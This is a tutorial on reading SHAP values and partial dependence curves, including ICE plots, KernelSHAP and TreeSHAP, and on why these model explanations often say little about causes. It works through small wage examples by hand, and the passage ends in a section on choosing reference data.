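# SHAP values and partial dependence curves: how to read them, and when they say anything about causes

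## What do SHAP values and partial dependence curves explain?

SHAP values and partial dependence curves describe how a machine-learning model turns its inputs into predictions. A SHAP value is the share of the gap between a single prediction and the model's average prediction that the method credits to one input. A partial dependence curve shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input varies. To draw one, an analyst sets that input to each of its values in turn, leaves every other input as it stands in the data, and plots the average prediction. Scientists now use tools of this kind to study crop yields, rainfall and personality traits. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that these researchers know they are describing a model, yet their work often implies that the effects they find also hold in the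 world. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Why a complex model needs explaining

A predictive model is a function, f, that takes a person's *features* (input variables such as age, schooling or place of residence) and returns a prediction, such as the person's wage. An ordinary linear regression is one such function, and its coefficients describe it completely. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A researcher predicts each student's mathematics grade from their Portuguese grade and gets 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade). Each number can be interpreted on its own. The predicted mathematics grade is about 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction.

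The researcher then fits a three-layer neural network to all the features in the dataset. Its mean squared error on students left out of the fitting is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the regression, so the typical error falls from about four grade points to three. Some of that improvement may come from the extra features rather than the network. However, she no longer has a table of coefficients to read. The network has weights instead, and a large weight can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

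Tree-based models, which are common in work with survey data, have the same problem. A decision tree sorts people by a chain of yes-or-no splits (degree or no degree, over 40 or not) and predicts the average outcome of each person's final group. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees. A boosted-tree model adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Either model may split on "degree" hundreds of times, above a split on age in one tree and below a split on city in another. No single number in the fitted model shows how much a degree changes the prediction, and an analyst could not work it out by reading every split.

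We can study a model without inspecting its internal workings by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a complex model has to be explained through a simpler approximation, whereas a simple model is its own best explanation.

The two tools have separate origins. The mathematics behind SHAP comes from game theory. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley worked out how much the prospect of playing a cooperative game is worth to each player, and proved that only one answer satisfies three simple axioms. Partial dependence plots come from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). He used them to interpret the boosted-tree models he was proposing, and pointed out that they work for any "black box" method. One of his two real datasets was social data, 9,409 questionnaires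 from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. He modelled income from 13 other answers, cut the average error to about 60% of what the best constant guess would give, plotted the six most influential features and found nothing surprising. Others had already applied Shapley's equations to predictive models when Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that only Shapley's values satisfy three conditions they thought any such method should meet. They named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and released software for it.

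### Three questions about one feature

A plot might rank "degree" first among the features a model uses to predict wages. Someone checking the model wants to know how it uses that feature. A labour economist may care more about the association between degrees and wages in the population. A school-leaver deciding whether to enrol has a causal question, which is what would happen to her wage if she got a degree. A plot that describes the model well can still be a poor guide to that causal effect.

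The question about the model concerns only f, so anyone who has the model can answer it by changing an input and running the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *model audit* and note that an auditor may reasonably care how the model behaves even for combinations of features that never occur in reality. An applicant who wants to know why a model made a particular prediction is asking the same question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts that applicant with a biologist who hopes to learn about genes, and finds that a different version of SHAP suits each.

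A summary of a model describes the population only if the model is good. For an algorithm that minimises squared error, the best possible model is the conditional mean E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among people with features X. If the fitted model is close to this ideal, a suitable summary of it can show how features and outcome are associated in the population. Friedman set the same condition for his partial dependence plots in 2001, writing that they inform about the underlying relationship to the extent that the fitted function at least qualitatively reflects the true one. Limited data and a poorly chosen algorithm both move the model away from the ideal, but an analyst can at least check its predictions on people who were not in the training data.

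No such check exists for the causal question. Zhao and Hastie (2019) give an example in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose that hours of study determine a student's grade. A teacher can then run the regression backwards to estimate from the grades how long each student studied, and the estimates may be quite good. But the backwards regression is useless as a guide to action, because giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long that student studied.

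In the notation of *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), the goal of a prediction task is to find the function f that minimizes the expected loss E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where ℓ measures how far a prediction misses. The goal of a causal task may instead be to find the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment (a degree, say) and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. The data contain only one of these outcomes for each person, so a model can predict every observed wage perfectly without determining the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

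Knowledge from outside the data fills the gap. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, argue that prediction needs experts only to choose the inputs and outputs and find good data, after which an algorithm can take over. A causal analysis of non-experimental data also needs experts to answer the question, because someone has to state which variables affect which. They add that no metric computed from such data can measure how accurate the causal answer is. As an example of the danger, they describe a model in which an earlier hospital stay predicts death from heart failure, which doesn't mean that hospitals should stop admitting people.

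That mistake is easy to spot, but the SHAP project's own documentation describes several that are harder to see. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, simulates 10,000 customers of a subscription business, fits a boosted-tree model to predict who will renew, and compares the SHAP values with the true effects, which are known because the data are simulated.

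| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs the customer reported | more reports, higher prediction | none |
| Discount offered | larger discount, lower prediction | small and positive |
| Advertising spend | more spending, higher prediction | none |
| State of the regional economy | better economy, higher prediction | positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report them, and renew. The data had no column for need, so the model used bug reports as a proxy. A finance department can still use this model to forecast revenue, since people who report bugs do renew more often, but that doesn't mean that adding bugs would increase renewals. The advertising result is more worrying because the dataset did contain everything that drove the spending. The algorithm favours simple models, and advertising spend summarised two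 features that did matter, so the model attributed to advertising effects that came from those features. It got the effect of the economy right because the economy was unrelated to the other features and to anything unmeasured. Dillon and colleagues built the simulation to make these points, so it doesn't show how often real studies go wrong. It does show that a model can predict well and still produce wrong signs and spurious effects.

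### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal researchers have names for the different ways a third variable can be related to a feature and an outcome. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) introduces them with invented figures for education and income. In this example, people with a college degree at age 30 earn $1,500 a week at age 40, and people without one earn about $700. The $800 gap is an association, and it would be the effect of a degree only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

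They probably differ in intelligence, which helps people get through college and may also raise their pay whether or not they go. Intelligence is then a *confounder*, a variable that causes both the feature of interest and the outcome. Confounding could account for some or all of the $800. Comparing equally intelligent people fixes this, provided that someone has measured intelligence well.

A *mediator* is a variable through which the feature affects the outcome. If college makes people sharper, and employers pay for that, then adult intelligence is a mediator between the degree and income. Comparing only people with equal adult intelligence would then show at best the *direct effect* of the degree, the part that does not pass through the mediator. The school-leaver was asking about the *total effect*, which includes all paths.

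A *collider*, the least intuitive of the three, is a variable that two others both cause. Holding it fixed creates a misleading association between them. Rohrer imagines that a psychological study's rigour is unrelated to how innovative it is, but that both help it get into a journal. Among published studies, the less rigorous ones will then tend to be more innovative, because they needed a lot of innovation to get in. A collider can also look like a sensible control variable, such as the father's education when someone is estimating how a mother's education affects her child's. According to *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, a paper on intergenerational mobility, the father's education is probably influenced both by the mother's (through who marries whom, for instance) and by unmeasured traits of his that also affect the child. Holding his education fixed creates an association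 between her education and those traits, which biases the estimate.

Adding more variables to a model can make a causal reading worse, and you can't tell from the data which variables will do so. Rohrer points out that if a survey measures education, intelligence and income only once, intelligence is partly a confounder and partly a mediator, and nobody can say how much of each. A predictive algorithm uses any variable that lowers the error, whether it is a confounder or a mediator.

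### A wage example with four people

A very small example is enough to work through both tools by hand. Four people have or lack a degree, and live in a city or outside one. A model predicts their hourly wage, in dollars, as

f(degree, city) = 10 + 6 × degree + 2 × city,

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Person | Degree | City | Predicted wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
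| B | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The average prediction is 14.5 dollars, which is the *baseline* for SHAP values. The prediction for person C is 18 dollars, 3.5 above the baseline, and the SHAP values divide that 3.5 between degree and city. A model this simple doesn't need SHAP, but it lets a reader check every later result against the formula.

The three questions have different answers here. In the model, a degree adds 6 dollars. If the four people actually earn what the model predicts, the graduates earn 18 dollars on average and the others 11, so the association between degree and wage is 7 dollars. The extra dollar appears because both graduates live in the city, while only one of the two non-graduates does.

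The same four rows and formula are compatible with several different effects of a degree. Growing up in a city and staying there may make people both more likely to study and better paid. City is then a confounder, and if there is no other, the effect is 6. Or graduates may move to cities because the graduate jobs are there. City is then a mediator, and if a degree raises the chance of living in a city from 50% to 100%, the total effect is 7, of which 6 is direct. Or rich parents may pay for the degree and also find their children good jobs, in which case the effect could be well below 6, or zero.

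The table contains no graduates who live outside a city. That combination lies outside the *support* of the data, meaning the combinations of features that actually occur, and using the model to predict a wage for it is *extrapolation*. The formula predicts 16 dollars an hour for such a person, but the data contain no wage to compare that with.

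## How is a partial dependence curve drawn, and what does its shape show?

A partial dependence curve for "degree" compares two averages: what the model would predict if nobody in the data had a degree, and what it would predict if everybody had one. For any feature x, the height of the curve is

PD(x) = E[f(x, other features)].

The expectation runs over the *marginal distribution* of the other features, meaning their distribution in the whole dataset, whatever value x happens to take there. With n people in the data, the estimate is a plain average:

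PD(x) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x, other features of person 1) + … + f(x, other features of person n)].

### From the data to the curve

Greenwell (2017) describes the procedure as a short loop in *pdp*, an article about an R package. The analyst chooses a grid of values for the feature. For each value, she copies the dataset, sets the feature to that value in every row, runs the model on the copy and averages the predictions. She then plots the averages against the grid values. If the feature is categorical, the grid is the list of categories and the plot is a bar chart.

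For "degree" in the wage example, the grid has two values:

| Person | City | Prediction with degree = 0 | Prediction with degree = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| D | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Average | | 11.5 | 17.5 |

The two points differ by 6 dollars, the coefficient of "degree" in the formula. The raw group averages of 11 and 18 dollars differ by 7 because that difference also includes half of the 2-dollar city premium. The partial dependence calculation averages over the same four people both times. Three of them live in the city, which adds 1.50 dollars to each average and cancels when we subtract.

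The group averages are much more misleading in the same comparison for "city". They are 10 and 16 dollars, a gap of 6, whereas the partial dependence values are 13 and 15, a gap of 2. Most of the gap between the group averages comes from differences in degrees.

In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman considered the group average as an alternative but objected that it mixes the model's dependence on a feature with associations among the features. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the group average can even show an effect for a feature the model ignores. If the wage formula were 10 + 2 × city, graduates would still average a dollar more than non-graduates, while the partial dependence curve for "degree" would be flat. The drawback of overwriting is that the 16 dollars in person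 A's row, for a graduate outside the city, is an extrapolation.

Software chooses the number, spacing and range of the points used to draw the curve, and a reader of the finished plot may not notice these choices. Greenwell's example uses 506 census tracts around Boston, which have 446 distinct values for the average number of rooms, and running the model over the data 446 times is rarely worth it. By default, the Python library scikit-learn uses 100 equally spaced points, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile according to its *partial_dependence* documentation. A default plot of income would therefore leave out the richest and poorest 5% of the sample. Molnar and colleagues prefer a grid of quantiles, because equal spacing puts many points in the empty stretches between typical values and outliers.

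Survey researchers also have to consider weights, because if a survey deliberately oversampled some group, a plain average describes the sample rather than the population. scikit-learn accepts sample weights for the average. The average can be taken over the training data or over cases held back from training. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) compared the two in simulations in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* and found a negligible difference in bias. Having more rows mattered more than which of the two was used.

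Tree-based models allow a shortcut that uses only the trees. At a split on the feature of interest, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the grid value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The height of the curve is the weighted average of the predictions in the final groups. Scikit-learn's user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, warns that the shortcut and the row-by-row method are likely to give different results when features are correlated.

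### What the curve recovers from the model

Friedman chose this average because it gives back the right component in two important cases. Suppose first that the model is additive, so that f(x, others) = g(x) + h(others). Averaging over the others leaves g(x) untouched and replaces h with its mean:

PD(x) = g(x) + E[h].

In the wage example, g is 6 × degree and E[h] is 10 + 2 × 0.75 = 11.5. The other features raise or lower the whole curve, but the difference between any two of its points depends only on g.

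Suppose instead that the model is multiplicative, f(x, others) = g(x) × h(others). Then PD(x) = g(x) × E[h], and the curve recovers g up to a constant factor. For example, suppose a degree raises the predicted wage by 60% and a city raises it by 20%, starting from 10 dollars. The partial dependence values are 11.50 dollars without a degree and 18.40 with one, and their ratio is exactly 1.6. Their difference is 6.90 dollars, but the degree adds 6 dollars for person A and 7.20 for each of the other three. Zhao and Hastie note that group averages have neither of these recovery properties.

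A flexible model fitted to real data need not have either form. Friedman's income model for shopping-mall customers was a sum of one-feature terms, so his plots described it completely. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 17,379 hourly records from a bike-hire scheme and found that one curve per feature, added together, reproduced only 70.3% of the variance in its predictions. The rest came from *interactions*, where one feature's effect on the prediction depends on the value of another.

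### Slopes, steps and plateaus

A rising stretch of the curve means that the average prediction goes up when the feature is changed from the lower value to the higher one in every case. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes several curves from a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals. Predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20°C, level off, and dip slightly near 30°C. They start to fall once humidity passes 60%. They also fall as wind speed increases, but stay level between 25 and 35 km/h, even though stronger wind should deter more people. The data had few such days, so the model probably could not learn anything useful about them. Small marks along the horizontal axis, called a rug, show where the cases lie and so help a reader spot plateaus where data are sparse.

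A tree can change its prediction only at a split, so curves from tree-based models are made of small jumps, and a jump at age 40 may just be where several splits happened to fall. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman took a generally smooth trend across many small jumps as a sign that the underlying function was smooth.

A single large step can suggest a threshold. Zhao and Hastie plotted predicted house prices in the Boston suburbs against the concentration of nitrogen oxides for three algorithms. Predicted prices hardly changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then dropped. The economists who first analysed these data had assumed that a home's value to its residents changes smoothly with air quality, and the curves don't support that. However, all three algorithms build their predictions from trees, so their agreement is weaker evidence for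 a sharp threshold than it looks. The curves also don't show by themselves whether pollution caused the drop.

A model that predicts poorly also produces misleading curves. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a known formula and compared the curves of three models with the true ones. A linear regression gave straight lines where the true relationship was curved. An overfitted random forest, with a low error on the training data and a much higher one on new data, gave noisy curves, especially near the ends of each feature's range. The third model had low error on both, and its curves were closest to the true ones. This is a reason to check the test error before interpreting a bump in a curve.

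### What the vertical axis measures

Some plots show the average prediction, and others show its difference from the overall average. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) uses the second kind, on which a wage curve would have the same shape but run from −3 to +3 dollars instead of from 11.50 to 17.50. Neighbouring panels may also have different vertical ranges, so a curve that spans 50 cents can look as steep as one that spans 6 dollars.

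When the outcome is a yes or no, such as being employed, the axis may show a probability p or the *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)). Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 90% only to 96%. A reader cannot convert a log-odds curve into a probability curve afterwards, because each point is an average over people. Two people with log-odds of 0 and 4 average 2, which corresponds to 88%, but their probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%.

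With default settings, the same scikit-learn command can plot two models of the same outcome on different scales. Scikit-learn normally plots probabilities for a classifier that provides them, but its shortcut for tree models always returns the model's raw score, which for a boosted-tree classifier is the log-odds.

### Flat curves and individual curves

The most serious misreading of a partial dependence curve is to take a flat line as proof that the model ignores the feature. Suppose a different model predicts the wages of the same four people from whether they have a degree and what type of job they do. A degree raises the prediction from 12 to 18 dollars in office jobs but lowers it from 18 to 12 in the skilled trades, perhaps because graduates started the trade later.

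| Person | Job | Degree = 0 | Degree = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | office | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| B | trade | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| C | office | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| D | trade | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Average | | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The partial dependence curve is a horizontal line at 15 dollars, although a degree changes every single prediction by 6.

The remedy is to plot the rows before averaging them. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) named each of these plots an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. An ICE curve shows the prediction for one case as the feature varies and its other features stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. In the table, two ICE curves rise and two fall, and they cross.

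Individual curves often start at such different levels that they are hard to compare. A *centred* ICE curve subtracts each person's prediction at a reference value, usually the lowest, so every curve starts at zero. In this example the centred curves end at +6 and −6. In the original wage model they all coincide, ending at +6, because that model is additive. Heiß and colleagues instead centre each curve on its own average, and note that any remaining spread must come from interactions. Whether a spread appears depends on the scale, however. Under the 60% premium, the centred curves end at 6 and 7.20 dollars, but on a logarithmic wage scale they would coincide.

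Goldstein and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated cases in which a feature's slope was −5 for about half the cases and +5 for the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. A boosted-tree model learned this pattern. Its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but its ICE curves split clearly into a rising group and a falling one. The multiplicative rule fails in the same way when E[h] is zero. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) plots a simulated case where the ICE curves are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, and their average is close to zero everywhere.

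Goldstein and colleagues modelled depression scores for 156 trial patients who had received cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence curve for treatment was flat, but the centred ICE curves ranged from about −3 to +3 points on the depression scale, a spread of almost a fifth of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

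With 156 patients and 37 background variables, a flexible model could easily produce such a pattern from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore generated 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment did not interact with any other variable, refitted the model to each, and hid the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer who guessed at random would pick the real plot one time in 20. The real plot for the depression data stood out clearly, which is decent evidence of some interaction with treatment, though the test doesn't show that marital status caused the spread. When they repeated the test for acidity in a model of wine ratings, the real plot was much harder to pick out.

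A curve that isn't flat can also misrepresent the cases it averages. In the bike-hire model that Gkolemis and colleagues studied, the hour of the day mattered most. The model predicted two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days, so one average curve describes neither kind of day well. Separate curves for subgroups like these raised the share of variance reproduced from 70.3% to 90.2%.

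Software can search for such subgroups. With thousands of cases, the ICE curves overlap too much to tell apart, so Britton clusters curves of similar shape and looks for a simple rule that describes each cluster. An easier option is to colour the curves by a second feature that the analyst already suspects of separating the subgroups.

### Two features at once

ICE curves can reveal an interaction without identifying the other feature involved. To check a particular pair, the analyst can draw a two-feature partial dependence plot by overwriting two columns instead of one, averaging the predictions for every combination of values, and showing the averages as a heat map or contour plot. For degree and type of job, the four cells are 12, 18, 18 and 12, so having a degree raises the average prediction by 6 for one type of job and lowers it by 6 for the other. If two features don't interact, the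 surface is the sum of their separate curves plus a constant.

Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* includes a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. The prediction hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, or on zirconium when gallium was at its lowest. As either one increased, the prediction depended more on the other, an interaction that separate curves for the two elements could not have shown.

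Thirteen features make 78 pairs, however, and a grid of 100 values for each feature means 10,000 passes over the data per pair. A two-feature plot also averages over all the other features, so it can still hide an interaction with a third. In the bike-hire model, the effect of the hour depended on whether it was a working day, and on days off it also depended on the temperature.

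## How are SHAP values calculated?

SHAP values explain why the model predicts 18 dollars an hour for person C, which a partial dependence curve can't do because it averages over everyone in the data. They divide the 3.5-dollar difference between C's prediction and the baseline among the features, using a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide a payoff they earn together.

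### From players to features

When employees earn a profit together, it isn't obvious how much of it each one earned, because what one employee adds depends on what the company already has. A salesperson adds a lot if there is a good product and nobody to sell it, but nothing if there is no product. Shapley's solution is to imagine the employees joining one at a time in a random order. Each employee's share is the rise in profit when they join, averaged over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this share as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any group of players.

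In SHAP, the players are a person's features and the payoff is the model's prediction. The calculation needs a payoff v(S) for every subset S of the features, which stands for the prediction when only the features in S are known. Most models can't run with missing inputs. One older method that Lundberg and Lee describe gets around this by training a separate model for every subset. SHAP keeps the original model and fills the gaps with values from a *reference dataset*, often a sample of the training data. To find v(S) for person C in marginal SHAP, the analyst keeps C's own values for the features in S, copies the rest from a row of the reference data and runs the model. She repeats this for every row and averages the predictions. (Conditional SHAP draws only on rows that match the features kept.)

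If S is empty, every input comes from the reference data and v(S) is the baseline. If S contains all the features, v(S) is the model's prediction for C. If S contains a single feature, v(S) is the height of that feature's partial dependence curve at C's value, provided both are calculated from the same data.

With p features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

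where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that j adds when it joins S. The first is a weight, and it comes from counting orders. The p features can join in p! different orders, and in |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S come first, then j, then the rest. The weight is therefore the share of orders in which j joins exactly that group. With three features, j joins first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It joins second, after one particular feature, in a sixth of them.

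### The city graduate

With the four people themselves as the reference data, the payoffs for person C, a graduate who lives in the city, are:

| Features kept at C's values | Predictions for the four rows | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10, 12, 18, 18 | 14.5 |
| degree | 16, 18, 18, 18 | 17.5 |
| city | 12, 12, 18, 18 | 15 |
| degree and city | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 |

Two features can join in only two orders. Degree raises the payoff by 3 dollars in both, from 14.5 to 17.5 if it joins first and from 15 to 18 if it joins second. City adds 0.5 dollars in both orders. The SHAP values are therefore +3 for degree and +0.5 for city, which add up to the 3.5-dollar difference between C's prediction and the baseline.

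Degree gets 3 dollars rather than 6 because half of the people behind the baseline already have degrees. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the feature's mean. For C that gives 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 and 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. They also give the model's intercept (10 dollars here) as the baseline, but that is right only in special cases, such as when every feature has a mean of zero.

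The order in which features are added matters when they interact. In the earlier multiplicative model, with its premiums of 60% for a degree and 20% for a city, the baseline is 15.10 dollars and C's prediction is 19.20. Degree adds 3.30 dollars if it is added first and 3.60 if it is added second, because its percentage premium then applies to a city wage. City adds 0.50 if first and 0.80 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 3.45 for degree and 0.65 for city.

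### What the axioms guarantee

The case for averaging over orders is that no other rule meets four conditions, which Laberge and Pequignot (2022) explain in terms of salaries in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. The salaries must add up to the profit the employees make together (efficiency). Employees who are equally productive in every team get equal pay (symmetry), and an employee who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of the two salaries, calculated separately (linearity). Shapley's own list had three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered players who add nothing (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

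Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* why only one rule is left. They start with a game that pays one dollar if everyone in a certain group takes part, and nothing otherwise. Players in the group are interchangeable, so they split the dollar equally, and everyone else gets zero because they add nothing. Any game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines the split for every game. In the multiplicative wage model, C's degree and city add 3.30 and 0.50 dollars on their own, and the two together add another 0.30. Splitting the 0.30 equally gives 3.45 for degree and 0.65 for city again. A SHAP value therefore includes a share of every interaction that involves its feature.

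Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from different conditions. The most distinctive is *consistency*, which requires that a feature's SHAP value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses an example to show how a plausible rule can violate this condition. A model puts a patient's risk at 80 points if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the average is 20, which leaves 60 points to divide for a patient with both symptoms. An older rule for trees adds the features in a single order, the order of the tree's splits. If the tree splits on fever first, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40.

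If every patient with a cough gets 10 extra points, cough becomes more important, so the new tree splits on it first. Under the older rule, cough's credit nevertheless falls from 40 to 25. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30. In the 2018 paper, 34 people were also asked to divide the original 60 points, and an equal split was the most common answer. This mildly supports the SHAP rule, though the case was very easy.

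An important limit of the uniqueness theorem is that it takes the payoffs v(S) as given. The axioms hold for v but may fail for the model f, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Suppose that living in a city added 6 dollars to the predicted wage, as much as a degree does. The model would treat the two features identically, but C's SHAP values would be 3 dollars for the degree and only 1.50 for the city, because three of the four people live there. Sundararajan and Najmi had called a similar result a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, and they seem right for this purpose, because a value further from its mean does more to explain why a prediction is far from the average.

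The theorem also doesn't prove that anyone needs the axioms. For example, the Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey mention as an alternative, gives every coalition equal weight, and its shares don't have to add up to the total.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula requires v(S) for all 2^p subsets, so each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Friedman's income model for shopping-mall customers had 13 features, which would mean 8,192 subsets. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and with 100 reference rows, explaining one person's prediction takes about 105 million model predictions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

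One option is to sample random orders instead of going through them all. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples subsets of features and uses each one to estimate every feature's value at once. It works with any model.

1. Draw a sample of subsets and write each as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature kept.
2. Compute v(S) for each row by filling in the other features from the reference data.
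3. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from the ones and zeros. A subset of s features gets the weight (p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)], where C(p, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
4. Fix the intercept at the baseline, and require the coefficients to add up to the person's prediction minus the baseline.

The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. For example, with four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125.

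For C in the multiplicative model, the regression has two rows to fit. Degree alone raises the payoff by 3.30 and city alone by 0.50, but the coefficients must add up to 4.10, which is 0.30 more than the sum of those effects. Both rows have the same weight, so least squares splits the 0.30 evenly, giving 3.45 for degree and 0.65 for city. Averaging over orders gives the same values. The two methods agree for any number of features if the regression uses every subset. Janzing and colleagues trace the least-squares form of the Shapley value to work by Charnes and others in 1988.

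Calculating SHAP values from a sample of subsets gives estimates that vary from run to run. In a small example in *Shapley Values* (2025), with 14 subsets and a known exact answer, the estimates converge to that answer as the sample grows. Drawing each subset together with its complement (the features it leaves out) improves the estimates a great deal. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that this is because the regression on paired subsets gives the same answer as one that also models interactions between pairs of features. Subsets can also be sampled without replacement, so that the sampling uncertainty falls to zero once every subset is included (*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, 2026).

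Because step 4 forces the values to add up, a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. It's safer to run KernelSHAP several times and see how much each value varies. Reducing the noise can take a lot of computing. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions of a 333-feature kidney-disease model with little noise, even with a single reference row.

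### TreeSHAP

For tree-based models, TreeSHAP calculates exact values without sampling subsets of features. It is fast because a tree has far fewer final groups, or *leaves*, than there are subsets. SHAP values are linear, so the values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, and the values for a whole reference dataset are the averages of the values for each reference row. The algorithm therefore only has to compare one person with one reference row in one tree at a time.

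One procedure for computing marginal SHAP values starts at the top of the tree and checks which way the person and the reference row go at each split. Laberge and Pequignot prove that this procedure is correct.

- If both go the same way, follow them, since the split makes no difference to this comparison.
- If they part, follow both branches. Note on one branch that the feature must come from the person, and on the other that it must come from the reference row.
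- If they part at a feature that already has such a note, follow whichever of the two the note names.

Suppose a case reaches a particular leaf only if *a* specific features come from the person and *b* others come from the reference row. Among the coalitions of these *a* + *b* features, only the one with exactly those *a* features reaches the leaf. Each of the *a* features then gets (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)! times the leaf's prediction added to its SHAP value, and each of the *b* features has *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)! times the same prediction subtracted. Other features get nothing from this leaf. Adding up these contributions over all the leaves gives the SHAP values.

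The original wage formula is easy to write as a tree that splits on degree and then on city. Comparing person C with person A, who has no degree and lives outside the city, gives:

| Leaf | Prediction | From C | From A | Degree | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| degree, city | 18 | both | none | +9 | +9 |
| degree, no city | 16 | degree | city | +8 | −8 |
| no degree, city | 12 | city | degree | −6 | +6 |
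| no degree, no city | 10 | none | both | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | | | +6 | +2 |

Person B also lives in the city, so comparing with B gives 6 dollars to degree and nothing to city. Comparing with D or with C itself gives zero to both. The averages over the four reference rows are 3 dollars for degree and 0.5 for city, as before.

The time this takes grows with the number of trees, leaves and reference rows. A second version of TreeSHAP needs no reference data. When a tree splits on a feature outside S, this version weights the branches by how many training rows went down each, as scikit-learn's shortcut for partial dependence does. Instead of repeating this for every subset, it moves down the tree once and records what proportion of the subsets of each size reach each branch, because the Shapley weights depend on subset size. Lundberg, Erion and Lee reduced the running time from order T × L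 × 2^p to order T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the most leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. They report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes how TreeSHAP's speed has led analysts to use it for other kinds of model. They train a tree model to imitate the original model, such as a neural network, and then run TreeSHAP on the tree model. The SHAP values are exact for the tree model, but they describe the original only as well as the tree model reproduces its predictions.

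### Choosing the reference data

Every SHAP value is a comparison with the reference data, so a different choice of rows changes the baseline and usually the values too. Here are C's values in the original wage model for five possible choices:

| Reference data | Baseline | Degree | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four people | 14.5 | +3 | +0.5 |
| person A | 10 | +6 | +2 |
| non-graduates (A and B) | 11 | +6 | +1 |
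| city residents (B, C and D) | 16 | +2 | 0 |
| graduates (C and D) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

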